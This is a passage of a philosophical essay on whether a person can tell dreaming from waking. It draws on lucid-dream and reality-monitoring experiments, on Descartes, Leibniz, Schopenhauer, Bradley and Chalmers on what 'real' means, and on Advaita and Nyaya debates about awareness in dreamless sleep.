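An eye signal could still be a practised habit. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, therefore asked sleepers questions they could not have prepared for. Teams in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States studied 36 people, including experienced lucid dreamers, beginners and one man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly and often brings on lucid dreams.

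A 19-year-old American who had had only two lucid dreams took a nap in the laboratory. After he signalled that he was dreaming, a researcher asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice, and he gave the same answer when the researcher repeated the question. His report afterwards was consistent with a lucid dream, sleep paralysis or a mixture of the two. Other sleepers received sums as flashes of light in Morse code, or answered yes-or-no questions by twitching the muscles used to smile or frown.

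Sleepers signalled lucidity in only 26% of the 57 sessions, and they answered at least one question correctly in about half of those. For comparison, the researchers also questioned people in REM sleep who neither signalled lucidity nor reported it later.

| Result | Lucid dreams (158 questions) | Non-lucid REM sleep (379 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 18% | 0.3% |
| Wrong answer | 3% | 0.3% |
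| Unclear answer | 18% | 3% |
| No answer | 60% | 97% |

Guessing is unlikely to explain the first column. The sums had at least four possible answers, so a guesser would be wrong about three times as often as right, but these sleepers gave 29 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. Three sleep experts scored the recordings without knowing when the questions came. For 26 of the 29 correct answers, all three judged that the person was in REM sleep.

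These results suggest that some dreamers can do the kind of simple sum that Descartes trusted even in a dream. They are hard to fit with the view that dreamers only imagine judging, because an imagined calculation would have to come out right and then move the dreamer's real eyes the right number of times. Soteriou can reply that lucid dreamers have regained some of their power to think, but that would not explain the case of one sleeper in Germany, who correctly answered 5 minus 2 without any sign of lucidity. This person reported lying in bed in the sleep laboratory, working on the sums, and added, "I am not aware that I am dreaming." But there was only one right answer in 379 attempts, so it may have been luck.

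All 29 correct answers came from just six people. Lucid dreamers this skilled are scarce, and the same people take part in study after study. In *Inducing Lucid Dreaming Based on a Contemplative Practice of Compassion*, only one participant became lucid overnight, and several earlier papers had already described his lucid dreams. Six people are enough to refute the claim that nobody can judge while asleep, but we can learn very little from them about what an ordinary dreamer can do.

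### How well do lucid dreamers judge?

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How sleeping minds decide*, had enough answers to measure how accurate such judgements are. They reanalysed 2020 recordings of people napping in a Paris hospital. A voice spoke either a French word or a made-up one, and the sleepers smiled or frowned to say which it was. Half the words were real, so guessing would be right about half the time. These are the results for the 27 people with narcolepsy, 21 of whom often had lucid dreams.

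| State | Correct on real words | Correct on made-up words | Average time to answer a real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 86% | 91% | 0.80 seconds |
| Lightest stage of sleep | 87% | 78% | 0.84 seconds |
| Lucid REM sleep | 77% | 67% | 1.36 seconds |

The lucid dreamers were slower and less accurate than when they were awake, but they could still do the task. Xia and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. Under this model, lucid dreamers gathered evidence less efficiently and required more of it before answering, as a careful person might when she knows she is tired.

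These dreamers might be more like people who are mildly drunk than the severely drunk people Williams had in mind. They may even be more capable than the figures suggest, because the researchers counted all the REM sleep in a lucid nap as lucid, including stretches when the sleeper may no longer have known they were dreaming. In non-lucid REM sleep, the researchers found no difference between responses to real and made-up words, but they had too few responses to rule one out. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to people without narcolepsy.

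A dreamer could be good at telling words from non-words and still never think about whether they are dreaming, because these are different tasks.

### Whether to believe what people say about their dreams

These studies depend on the dreamer's reports both during the dream and after waking. The eye signal means "I am dreaming" only because the dreamer agreed to that meaning beforehand, and the researchers rely partly on what she says afterwards to confirm that she meant it. Dream reports are often distrusted because people forget most of their dreams and describe the rest after waking.

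Daniel Dennett took the doubt furthest, suggesting that we may experience nothing during sleep. Instead, a ready-made dream may enter memory on waking, like a cassette going into a player, so that the dreamer remembers events she never experienced. A dream reported in the nineteenth century by the French writer Alfred Maury seems to fit this idea. He dreamed at length about the French Revolution, ending with his own execution, and woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck.

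Signals sent during sleep are strong evidence against Dennett's suggestion, at least for lucid dreams, because dreamers can use them to mark the beginning and end of an action before they wake. Timed this way, some actions take slightly longer in a dream than in waking life. The evidence for ordinary dreams is less direct, because they contain no such signals. *A dream EEG and mentation database* combines data from 2,643 awakenings of 505 people and finds that brain recordings made before waking can predict whether a person will report an experience, which would be odd if dreams began only on waking.

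Windt argues that researchers should trust dream reports collected under good conditions, especially right after waking someone in a laboratory. Her reasons are that real experiences during sleep best explain why people give these reports, and that a science of dreaming could not begin without trusting them. She accepts that individual reports can be wrong.

Dream reports seem reliable about whether a dream occurred and roughly what it was like, but less reliable about the details. Konkoly's team could compare what sleepers remembered with what the laboratory had recorded, which is rarely possible with dreams. One man answered 4 minus 0 correctly but woke up sure that the question had been 4 plus 0. A German sleeper who answered 5 minus 2 remembered it as 6 minus 3. Others forgot the whole exchange. So when someone says that she carefully considered whether she was dreaming, it is safer to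 believe that the question occurred to her than to trust her account of her reasoning.

### False awakenings

A false awakening is a dream in which someone believes they have woken up. A person with a sleep disorder, quoted in *The experience and impact of living with idiopathic hypersomnia*, describes dreaming that they woke up, brushed their teeth, showered, had breakfast and got dressed for work. They then woke up still in bed and running late.

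False awakenings are common. Researchers surveyed 974 people aged 10 to 87 on the streets of Moscow, according to *Sleep Paralysis and Lucid Dreaming*. *Awake or Sleeping?* reports that 45% had had at least one false awakening and 7% had them often. Lucid dreams are about as widespread. *Lucid dreaming incidence* (2016) combines fifty years of studies and estimates that 55% of people have had one and 23% have one at least monthly. The figures for both experiences depend on people's memory and on how they understood the question. Benjamin Baird, a lucid dream researcher, says in BrainFacts' *The Fascinating Neuroscience of Lucid Dreaming* that only about one person in 1,000 has lucid dreams spontaneously "on a regular basis", so estimates of how many people have them regularly depend heavily on what counts as regular.

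People who are good at recognising dreams still seem to mistake some of them for waking. In *False awakenings in light of the dream protoconsciousness theory*, Buzzi surveyed habitual lucid dreamers because they report so many false awakenings. Konkoly and colleagues also note that a dreamer can know she is dreaming at one moment and believe she is awake the next.

An outside observer may find it easier than the dreamer does to tell a false awakening from waking. *Exploratory study of non-ordinary states of consciousness during sleep* compared the brain recordings of three people during false awakenings with recordings of the same people awake, and could separate the two in every case. However, the sample was very small, and the three false awakenings did not look much alike.

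Some dreamers judge correctly that they are dreaming, but many others never raise the question. Mutz and Javadi (2017) say in *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* that dreamers in REM sleep typically feel awake. The person brushing their teeth probably gave the question no more thought than people do on a normal morning. Other dreamers do ask and get it wrong, as Descartes remembered doing. Nobody knows how many, because the surveys only count people who have had a false awakening. The woman needs to know how often people ask whether they are awake, and what share of their answers are wrong, to work out how far to trust her own judgement that she is awake.

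She can still learn something from them. She has just opened her eyes and seen a glass beside her bed, and false awakenings imitate this situation. She could reasonably be slightly less sure that she is awake now than she will be at work in the afternoon.

These mistakes do not refute the asymmetry reply, because the people who made them were asleep. But waking people are not always sure that they are awake. *Benefits and concerns of seeking and experiencing lucid dreams* quotes someone who, after a string of false awakenings, "had to do a reverse reality check" to find out whether they were awake.

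### How waking people tell seeing from imagining

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to look at a wall and imagine objects on it, such as a tomato. Without telling them, she projected faint pictures of the same objects onto the wall. All the participants thought they were imagining the pictures.

Psychologists found this hard to repeat, because people start looking for real pictures once they suspect there may be some. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by testing each person only once. Ten times, volunteers looked at flickering noise on their screens, imagined a pattern of tilted stripes and rated how vivid it was. The tenth time, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise, just strong enough to see, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. The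 researchers then asked whether there had been any stripes on the screen.

Among the 272 people in the final sample, 41% correctly said the stripes were real when they matched the imagined ones, and 25% did when they did not match. If people simply discounted whatever they were trying to imagine, as Perky's results suggest, they should have missed the matching stripes more often. In the matching group, those who said "real" also rated their own imagery as more vivid, at 3.1 on a five-point scale against 2.2 for the others.

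Dijkstra and Fleming explain this with a simple model. The brain adds the imagined signal to the one from the eyes, and the person judges the result to be real if the total passes a threshold:

total strength = imagined signal + (weight × signal from the eyes)

Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and the weight is 1. A faint real pattern with a strength of 1 does not pass by itself, but it passes if the person is also imagining the same pattern with a strength of 2. An imagined pattern with a strength of 3 passes even when the screen shows only noise. In a second experiment, the researchers showed 339 people only noise, and about 40 said they had seen real stripes. These people again reported more vivid imagery than the rest.

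Dijkstra and Fleming also looked at earlier brain scans of 35 people. Activity in three regions towards the front of the brain, including the anterior insula, rose or fell with the vividness of an experience, whether the person was seeing something or imagining it. For *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra and a larger team scanned people while they judged whether a pattern was real or imagined. The sample was small, with 26 volunteers according to Newsio. The judgement depended on the combined strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that helps process vision. Changes in this activity from trial to trial predicted when someone would confuse an imagined pattern with a real one. A network at the front of the brain was also involved in the judgement. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau,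 2025) describes this network as monitoring the signals from the fusiform gyrus.

David Hume made a similar claim in the eighteenth century, that people take vivid appearances to be real and fainter ones to be imaginary. *Imagery* points out that vividness can't be the only clue, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects. It adds that it also matters whether they can summon an image and move it at will. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, agree that no single clue is enough. Imagination reuses the machinery of perception, because a person working out whether a couch will fit through a door needs what she has learned from seeing objects move. Control isn't enough on its own, because some images come to mind unbidden and people also use deliberate control when they pay attention to real things. So the brain probably weighs several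 clues, and strength is one of the most important.

### The feeling that something is real

These volunteers were all awake, and stripes on a screen are much simpler than a well with water in it. But if something similar happens in sleep, it would help explain why the well seemed real. The images in a vivid dream may be strong enough to pass the threshold, with little coming in from the eyes to compete with them. The same process would also explain how a dreamer can distinguish a cup she pictures from a well she seems to see, as Gaudapada said dreamers do, because the cup might be a weaker image than the well.

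The feeling that something is real can also persist after a person realizes it is misleading. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) gives lucid dreaming as an example, because the dream still feels real to someone who knows that it is not.

In ordinary life the feeling is a fairly good guide. Imagined things are usually fainter than seen ones, so a strong signal usually means that something other than the person's imagination is producing it. But this falls far short of showing that the thing exists apart from all minds. Vasubandhu could accept every result in these experiments and say that some cognitions come from a person's own imagining and others from elsewhere, including other minds, and that the second kind are usually stronger. A realist would say that the stronger ones come from a screen that would exist even if nobody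 looked at it, but the volunteers would give the same answers whichever view was right.

The mistaken answers don't support the idealist's argument either. Kumarila's point about dreams applies to them, since the researchers could tell that an answer was wrong only because they knew what was on the screen.

All the sleep studies assume that the people running them were awake and the machines were really recording. This assumption is harmless in an argument against Malcolm, since he never doubted that there were laboratories with sleepers in them. But it matters a great deal in an argument against Descartes, because if the woman seriously doubts that she is awake, she also has to doubt whether anyone ever asked a sleeping man for 8 minus 6. She may have dreamed that she read about it.

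## Measures by which waking could be more real than dreaming

A thirsty woman who wakes from a dream of a well would say that the glass beside her bed is more real than the well, and nearly everyone would agree. It is harder to say what makes this true. The usual answer is that the glass, unlike the well, fits in with the rest of her life.

### Joining up with the rest of life

At the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes distinguishes waking from dreaming by how events connect in memory. By then he believed he had proved that God exists and is not a deceiver, and he dismissed his earlier doubts as "hyperbolical and ridiculous". In the Sixth Meditation, excerpted in *Selections from Meditations*, he observes that memory never connects his dreams with each other and with the course of his life, as it does waking events. If a man suddenly appeared and vanished, and Descartes could not see where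 he had come from or gone to, he would have reason to think the man a phantom. If he can tell where a thing came from and connect it with the rest of his life without a gap, he is sure he is awake.

The glass passes this test. The woman remembers filling it and carrying it to her room, but she has no idea how she got to the well.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes read the *Meditations* before publication and sent Descartes sixteen objections. In the first, he agreed that no criterion separates dreams from waking, and complained that Plato had discussed the matter long ago. In the last, he asked whether someone could dream that his dream fits in with a long series of past events (*Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, 2006, a modernised text of the exchange). Such a dreamer would accept an invented past as readily as waking people accept their real one.

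Descartes replied that a dreamer may dream that he connects his dream with past events, but cannot really do so, and will easily see his mistake when he wakes. If the woman dreams that she has drunk from the well since childhood, she has only dreamed that she connected the well with her life. Descartes's reply is very close to the asymmetry reply that Williams made three centuries later, and both help the woman only if she is awake.

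Hobbes also objected to Descartes's claim that all certainty depends on knowing the true God. If the claim is right, an atheist cannot use his memory to work out that he is awake; otherwise, people can know they are awake without knowing God. Descartes answered that an atheist can infer from his memory that he is awake but cannot be certain that this test is good enough, because he doesn't know that a truthful God made him. So in Descartes's view a connected memory is evidence of being awake and God guarantees that evidence, though someone who doubts the guarantee still has the evidence.

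### Leibniz and the dream that is real enough

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, a German philosopher two generations younger than Descartes, worked out the evidence in more detail. *Phenomenalism and Corporeal Substance in Leibniz* (Adams, 1983) draws on an essay of about 1684 in which Leibniz explains how to tell whether a phenomenon (something that appears to us) is real or imaginary. A real phenomenon is vivid, with intense enough light, colour or heat. It is complex, so people can examine it with several senses and keep making new experiments on it. It is also harmonious, meaning that its parts explain one another or that one fairly simple hypothesis explains them all.

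Leibniz also judges a phenomenon by how it fits with things outside it, including how similar things have behaved before, the whole of a person's life, and what other people report. He thought the strongest proof, sufficient by itself, was success in predicting future phenomena from past and present ones.

The glass is more real than the well if predictability is the measure. At bedtime the woman can predict that the glass will still be full in the morning, but nothing she knows would let her predict a well. Predictions can also come true inside a dream, however. She expected the well water to relieve her thirst, and it did until she woke. Hobbes's objection applies here too, since a dreamer could misremember what she had predicted and count a failure as a success.

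Leibniz admitted that none of these marks is a proof. They give "moral certainty", a very high probability, but a well-ordered dream could, without contradiction, have all of them. Descartes had argued that God would be a deceiver if bodies did not cause our perceptions. Hobbes objected that doctors sometimes deceive patients for their health and do no wrong. Leibniz thought there might be no deception at all, because our nature may not be capable of real phenomena. In that case, he thought, we should thank God for appearances that at least agree with one another and are just as useful as real phenomena.

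Leibniz would call life "real enough" even if all of it were a dream, provided it never deceived us when we reasoned well. Adams concludes that Leibniz used "real" in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a phenomenon is real if it fits into a single orderly system that all perceivers share, of the kind a finished science would describe. In the stronger sense, it must also express real substances, which Leibniz called monads and thought of as simple, mind-like things.

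The glass is real in the weaker sense and the well is not. To be real in this sense is to fit the system, so coherence is more than a sign that the woman is awake. She can't find out whether the glass is also real in the stronger sense by comparing it with more of her experience, because the comparisons would come out the same if there were no monads.

Adams also points out that, because Leibniz believed every monad always perceives the whole universe, however obscurely, it is unclear how anything that appears to us could be false. He suggests on Leibniz's behalf that someone who hallucinates a pink rat is really perceiving an event in his own body, and only the rat is imaginary. By the same reasoning, the woman's dream could be a confused but true perception of her dry throat. She would then be perceiving something in the real world, even though the well was not part of it.

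### Schopenhauer's long dream

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer doubted that coherence could separate life from dreams, except in a relative way. In section 5 of the first volume of *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he first rejects vividness as a test, because people only ever compare a present perception with a remembered dream, and the memory may be much fainter than the dream was.

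Schopenhauer then considers Immanuel Kant's answer, that life differs from dreams because causal laws connect its events. He replies that events inside a dream are connected in the same way. The woman's thirst goes away because she drinks at the well. The connection breaks only between one dream and another, or between a dream and waking life. So Kant can only mean that life is one long series of events, connected throughout, and that the events of each dream are connected to each other but not to that series.

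Schopenhauer adds that people could hardly use this test. A man who remembers a conversation from ten years ago cannot trace every cause and effect that links it to the present, but he doesn't conclude that he dreamed it. Schopenhauer thinks the only sure way to tell a dream from waking life is to wake up, because then a person experiences the break in the causal connection.

Sometimes the break is hard to notice. Schopenhauer borrows an example from Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which a man preoccupied with a plan accidentally falls asleep in his clothes. He dreams about the plan and later mistakes the dream for something that happened. He then has to resort to Kant's test. If he cannot find out whether the event had any causal connection with the present, he will never know whether he dreamed it.

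Schopenhauer compares life and dreams to the pages of a single book. During the day we read the pages in order, and at night we leaf through and read one here and there, sometimes familiar and sometimes new. A page read at night seems cut off from the rest, but the whole daytime reading also begins and ends abruptly, so it is just a longer page. He concludes that, from a standpoint outside both, life and dreams do not differ in nature, and that the poets are right to call life a long dream.

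Schopenhauer's comparison doesn't establish this. A short story and an accurate biography both start and stop, and both hold together, but only the biography describes someone who lived. Life and dreams could likewise share the features Schopenhauer mentions and differ in others. Waking up is also a somewhat less certain way to tell them apart than he thinks, because in a false awakening a dreamer also experiences a break and believes that her real life has resumed. Only a genuine awakening is a reliable sign, and she would need some other way to know that she had had one.

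Schopenhauer did not base his idealism on dreams. He argued that an object is always an object for someone who perceives it, which would be true of the glass even if nobody had ever dreamed. He denied that this makes the glass an illusion. He treated the question about dreams as a separate one, which people ask because they have dreams.

The short series and the long one also differ in what the woman can explain from within each. When she is awake, she can say that she dreamed of the well between midnight and one o'clock, and that she did so because she was thirsty. While she was at the well, she could not have explained the glass or the bedroom in terms of anything there.

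### Bradley and the body one has now

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley considered this reason for ranking waking first and rejected it in "On My Real World", a chapter of *Essays on Truth and Reality* (1914) in which he asks why a person calls one particular world real. Bradley was also an idealist, who held that reality is one and consists solely of idea or experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

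Bradley answers that my real world contains whatever is continuous in space with my body, and in time with what happens to that body and what it does. By "my body" I mean my waking body, but he argues that calling it that only picks out the body I have as I ask the question. The woman also had a body at the well, and drank with it. She can do nothing with that body now, so in one sense it is unreal. If she had thought of the glass during the dream, it would have been just as far out of reach.

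Bradley imagines an opponent who replies that the waking world is more rational. The opponent says it is wider and more consistent, has room for other people and a long past, and can contain the dream worlds, while none of them can contain it. The first of Bradley's two answers is that this isn't always true. He says the mind is wider in some dreams and hypnotic states than in normal life. A person in such a state may remember normal life well, but remember nothing of the state after returning to normal.

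The second is that the opponent compares the two states only while awake, using evidence he collected while awake. A dream that looks narrow and isolated to someone awake might belong to an orderly world of its own. A dreamer who can recall a little of her waking life might find it more distracted and limited than her dream. If she decides that the dream is more real, she is following the opponent's own principle.

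Bradley gives little support for his first answer. He describes no dream that was wider than waking life, and he concedes that dreams are in general narrower and less consistent, and that dreamers do not cooperate in a shared environment. Lucid dreams would have helped his case. For example, the young American who was asked, while asleep, to subtract 6 from 8 remembered what he had agreed to do when awake, so his dream did to some extent contain waking life.

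But lucid dreams also weaken the second answer, because someone who knows he is dreaming can compare the two states from inside the dream. If he thinks of the laboratory where his body is lying and expects to wake up there, he is treating waking as the wider world. Bradley could answer that the dreamer learned to rank the states this way while awake. That is true, but then it's hard to see what an impartial comparison would be like, and Bradley cannot fault the opponent for failing to make one.

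He does think that each of us must treat the waking world as real for nearly every purpose, because we have to act, and we can act only in the world we find ourselves in. Other worlds may be better or more real, and we might wake up in one tomorrow, but they are no use to us now.

This priority sounds purely practical, but Bradley says that a person's picture of the real world is also true in theory, so far as it presents the facts fully and harmoniously. Elsewhere in the book he says that a thing is more real the more of the whole it includes and expresses. By that standard, the glass is more real than the well on the evidence anyone has. Bradley shows only that this evidence doesn't cover every dream or every possible world, and the woman never claimed that it did.

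Bradley also distinguishes being real as a fact from having value. He thinks that all worlds are equally worthless as bare facts, and that it makes no difference whether something happens in a dream or in waking life. A world's value depends on whether people achieve goodness, beauty and truth there. He mentions a story by Théophile Gautier in which a priest named Romuald leads a second life at night, and says that such a double existence might conceivably be fact. On Bradley's view, Romuald's nights could matter as much as his days. But Romuald could care about his nights for that reason and still believe that he had dreamed them.

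### Chalmers's five senses and a sixth

The philosopher David Chalmers lists other things that people may mean by "real". In *Reality+* (2022) he argues that virtual reality is genuine reality, and he distinguishes five senses of the word:

- **Existence.** The thing exists.
- **Causal power.** It can affect other things.
- **Mind-independence.** It does not depend on someone's mind.
- **Non-illusoriness.** It is not an illusion.
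- **Genuineness.** It is a true example of its kind and not a counterfeit.

Vaidya's *A Śaṅkaran Engagement with David Chalmers on Reality and Consciousness* (*Parispanda*, 2025) illustrates the argument with a cup and a video game character. The character exists in the game, can interact with the players, and depends on the game rather than on a player's mind. It is also genuine and not an illusion. If these are the reasons for calling the cup real, the character is real too. Chalmers holds that the objects around people who have spent their whole lives in a computer simulation would also be real. Leibniz had said something similar about a lifelong dream that never misled us.

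It is less clear how many of the senses of "real" an object must satisfy. Vaidya first describes the game character as real in all five, then reports that Chalmers counts virtual objects as real in at least four. Yet in the first premise of the summary, Vaidya counts an object as "genuinely real" if it is real in any one sense. That standard is very easy to meet, and dreamed objects may well meet it.

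Vaidya then adds a sixth sense of "real", permanence in time, which is the one Shankara uses. Gaudapada argued for it from the fact that things begin and end. By that measure, neither the cup nor the game character is real. Vaidya defended this strict reading of Shankara in earlier work, but here adopts a graded one, in which pure consciousness is the most real and changing things are less real but not fictions. Vaidya says virtual and ordinary objects are equally real on the graded reading, because both are less real than pure consciousness.

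That doesn't follow, because two things can both fall short of full reality and still differ in how real they are. Vaidya also says that continuity over time determines a thing's grade of reality, and that this is why Shankara ranks clay above the pot. By that rule, a cup that lasts thirty years should be more real than a virtual cup that a player deletes after an evening, and both should be more real than a cup that appears in a dream for ten minutes. Vaidya can keep the equality only by treating everything below pure consciousness as a single grade, but then the clay and the pot would be equally real too.

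### Three cups

The table below applies all six senses to a cup on the kitchen table, a cup in a video game and a cup in a dream. The plain entries are the verdicts that Vaidya reports or argues for, though those in the middle column concern virtual objects in general and a game character in particular. **The entries in italics extend the test to dreams, which Vaidya does not discuss.**

| Sense of "real" | Waking cup | Virtual cup | Dreamed cup |
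|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes, in the game | *Yes, in the dream* |
| Causal power | Yes | Yes, it can affect players | *Perhaps, on the dreamer* |
| Mind-independence | Yes | Yes, it depends on the game | *No, it depends on the dreamer* |
| Non-illusoriness | Yes | Yes | *No, except perhaps in a lucid dream* |
| Genuineness | Yes | Yes | *No* |
| Permanence | No | No | *No* |

Several of these entries are debatable. If a virtual cup counts as real because it exists in a game, a dreamed cup should count as real because it exists in a dream, since nobody denies that the image occurred. Anyone who insists that a real cup must exist somewhere like a kitchen has to reject the virtual cup too.

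A dreamed cup of scalding tea might startle the woman awake. A realist will say that the dream, rather than the cup, startled her, just as he said of the dreamed partner in Vasubandhu's example. But he could equally say that the computer, rather than the virtual cup, affects the players. To claim that the virtual cup has effects and the dreamed cup doesn't, he needs to show that the program contains something that counts as the cup and that the dreamer's brain contains nothing that does.

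Mind-independence separates the virtual cup from the dreamed one most clearly. If a player falls asleep, the virtual cup stays where it is and other players can pick it up, whereas the dreamed cup is gone when the woman stops dreaming. Ramanuja would disagree about the dreamed cup, because he believed that God creates the things people dream of. Mind-independence here is also weaker than the realist's, because it requires only that the cup not depend on the mind of the person using it. Berkeley, who distinguished real ideas by their strength and order, could accept this weaker kind and still deny that the cup would exist without any minds.

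The dreamed cup is an illusion if the dreamer mistakes it for a solid thing on a table, as an ordinary dreamer does. A lucid dreamer knows the cup isn't solid, although it may still feel real to her.

A critic might reject Vaidya's "yes" on genuineness, because a virtual cup that cannot hold tea is not obviously a cup. The same is true of a dreamed cup. But other things can be genuine even in a dream. If the sleeper in the laboratory really took 6 from 8, he did a genuine subtraction.

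Whether the waking cup is more real than the dreamed one depends on what "real" means. The two tie on bare existence. They also tie on permanence if it is all-or-nothing, but the waking cup is ahead if lasting longer counts. The waking cup is also ahead on mind-independence, genuineness and, in most dreams, non-illusoriness. The dreamed cup is not ahead in any sense in the table. The Brihadaranyaka Upanishad ranked dreams above waking, but it judged them by how well each state reveals the self. A state could do that well even if everything that appears in it is unreal in all six senses.

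### What a person can check without leaving the state

Suppose the woman has a cup in front of her and doesn't know whether she is awake. She can confirm that something appears to her, which shows that it exists in the weakest sense. She can test its causal powers by filling it and drinking from it, but the water at the well passed much the same test. She can compare it with other cups to see whether it is genuine, but she could be dreaming those too.

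Illusions are easier to expose than to rule out. The dreamer on the mountain noticed the length of a shadow and realized, without waking, that the scene was not what it seemed. If the woman finds nothing odd about her cup, she has learned only that she hasn't found a flaw yet. Coherence has the same limit as a test, and she also has to rely on her memory to judge it.

Permanence is the easiest measure to check and the least helpful. If a cup breaks, a person knows that it was not permanent, whether she is awake, playing a game or dreaming. Because the result is the same in each state, it cannot show her that one is more real than another.

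If she is awake, some of her other checks may give her knowledge, according to the asymmetry reply. She can see that the cup holds water and remember where she bought it. She may also know that it doesn't depend on her mind the way a dreamed cup would, because it was there when she came back and someone else had washed it.

She cannot learn from any of this whether the cup would exist if there were no minds. She cannot compare a cup that people perceive with one that nobody perceives, because she would have to perceive both. Leaving a camera running in the empty kitchen wouldn't help, since she would have to look at the film.

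## Whether awareness continues in dreamless sleep

The woman who dreamed of the well also slept for an hour or two without dreaming. She could not examine anything during that time, so she can only describe it after waking. Advaitins think that what she says then is enough to show that she was aware throughout.

In Chandogya Upanishad 8.11, Prajapati tells Indra that the self is the person who sleeps soundly and sees no dream. Indra leaves satisfied but turns back on the road. He objects that such a sleeper does not know himself as "I am this" and does not know anyone else either. He says the sleeper is as good as destroyed, and he sees nothing good in that. Prajapati admits that Indra has a point and keeps him as a student for another five years.

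In Brihadaranyaka 4.3.23, Yajnavalkya draws the opposite conclusion about the same sleeper. He says the sleeper does not see, yet is still seeing, because a seer's sight cannot be destroyed. The sleeper sees nothing because there is no second thing, apart from him, to see. In the next seven verses, Yajnavalkya makes the same claim about smelling, tasting, speaking, hearing, thinking, touching and knowing.

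Indra and Yajnavalkya agree that the sleeper is aware of no objects, but Indra thinks awareness has stopped, while Yajnavalkya thinks it continues without objects. The two cases may be hard to tell apart, just as a person standing behind a torch pointed at a clear night sky may not be able to tell whether it is on, because it lights up nothing.

Prasad (2000), in *Dreamless Sleep and Soul*, objects that seeing requires an eye, something to see and someone who sees, so it is hard to understand what seeing would be without the first two. Advaitins answer that the self reveals itself, as the sun shines without help from a lamp. But that is only a comparison, and Yajnavalkya's own reason, that sight is indestructible, is what Indra doubts. To convince Indra, an Advaitin needs evidence from sleep itself.

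### The argument from memory

The philosopher Evan Thompson traces the argument to a third- or fourth-century commentary on the *Yoga Sutras*, the founding text of the Yoga school. According to his *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015), the *Sutras* define sleep as a state of mind based on an "absence". The commentators took this to mean the absence of an object rather than of consciousness. They also noticed that people describe their sleep differently when they wake up, as peaceful, restless or heavy.

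Shankara uses the same evidence in his commentary on Yajnavalkya's account of the light people see by. In the translation quoted in ombhurbhuva's *Evan Thompson on the 'memory' of having been in a state of...* (2015), he says people wake with "the remembrance that we slept happily and knew nothing". He concludes that these people must have some light besides the ordinary ones.

Step by step, the argument is:

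1. On waking, the woman says, "I slept well and knew nothing."
2. She says this from memory. She does not work it out.
3. People can remember only what they have experienced.
4. So while she was asleep she experienced both the peace and the not-knowing.
5. Nobody can experience anything without being aware, so she was aware in dreamless sleep.

Vasubandhu replies to the realist that a memory requires only an earlier cognition. This doesn't weaken the Advaitin's argument, because the Advaitin is trying to prove only that there was a cognition during dreamless sleep.

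Step 2 is much less secure. "I slept well" may just describe how the woman feels now, clear-headed and rested. Prasad complains that Advaitins jump from a relaxed feeling in the morning to bliss during the night.

"I knew nothing" is odder still, because if it is a memory, it is a memory of an absence. Someone who opened a drawer yesterday and found it empty can have such a memory, because they can remember that there was no letter in it. If they never opened the drawer, they would also have no memory of a letter, but they wouldn't be remembering its absence. The Advaitin has to show that the sleeper was aware of the absence during dreamless sleep and doesn't just lack memories from that time.

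Advaitins hold that the whole mind, including the sense of being someone, shuts down in dreamless sleep, so it is unclear how a person who wakes could remember that *she* slept well. They answer that her sense of "I" returns when she wakes and attaches to a lingering impression of not-knowing, which she then takes to be her own. Thompson calls this answer clever, but it doesn't explain how the impression formed while the mind was shut down.

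Yoga philosophers avoided the difficulty by holding that the mind keeps working below the surface in deep sleep. Thompson points out that modern research supports them, since the brain strengthens and reorganises memories during deep sleep. But researchers think it does so unconsciously, so their findings are not evidence that the sleeper is aware.

### The Nyaya reply

The Nyaya philosophers deny step 2 and say the woman infers that she knew nothing. She feels rested, the clock has moved on two hours and she remembers nothing in between, so she concludes that she slept soundly. She can draw this conclusion without reasoning consciously, as people do when they see smoke and think of fire.

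Thompson sets out the inference in the standard Nyaya form, relying on how Advaita opponents understood it. The thesis is that I knew nothing in dreamless sleep. The reason is that I was not awake, or that my senses and mind were not working. The general rule is that a person in that condition knows nothing, and the example is someone who has fainted or been hit on the head.

Advaitins object that the woman cannot establish the reason, because she was asleep and could not have observed that her senses and mind were inactive. If she says they must have been inactive because she knew nothing, she is arguing in a circle. If she says instead that they feel refreshed now, she needs to know that senses that feel refreshed have been inactive, and to learn that from her own case she would have had to notice them being inactive. If she appeals to a further inference, the same question comes up again.

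Thompson finds this rebuttal persuasive, as does Jennifer Windt in her reply to him, but it seems weaker than they think. The woman can't watch herself sleep, but she can watch her sister, who sleeps through a knock at the door, doesn't answer to her name, and wakes up refreshed with no idea that anyone called. After seeing enough sleepers like this, she can reasonably conclude that sleep affects her in the same way. People use much the same inference to know that they have brains, since hardly anyone has seen their own.

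An Advaitin can reply that the sister may have been aware without showing it, and nothing in her behaviour rules that out. But the woman can still make the inference without relying on memory, and the rebuttal was supposed to show that she could not.

K. C. Bhattacharya, a modern Advaitin whom Prasad quotes, has a more ambitious argument. He says that people can infer only what resembles something they have been presented with, and that they can know the absence of consciousness only from within. He accepts the consequence that we could never justifiably infer that an object lacks consciousness. By that standard we have no good reason to think that a teacup is unconscious, which suggests that something is wrong with the premises. People also know from waking life what it is like to find out that they had not known something, as when someone learns at breakfast that there was a knock at the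 door.

Advaitins have a stronger argument when they say that a lack of memory does not prove a lack of awareness. Thompson gives the example of surgical patients on low doses of anaesthetic, who can sometimes hold a conversation by hand signals and later deny that they were ever awake.

But this example also weakens step 2. When the patient says that she knew nothing, she cannot be remembering a state of not-knowing, because she was answering questions at the time. So people can sincerely and confidently say what the woman says on waking without having any such memory.

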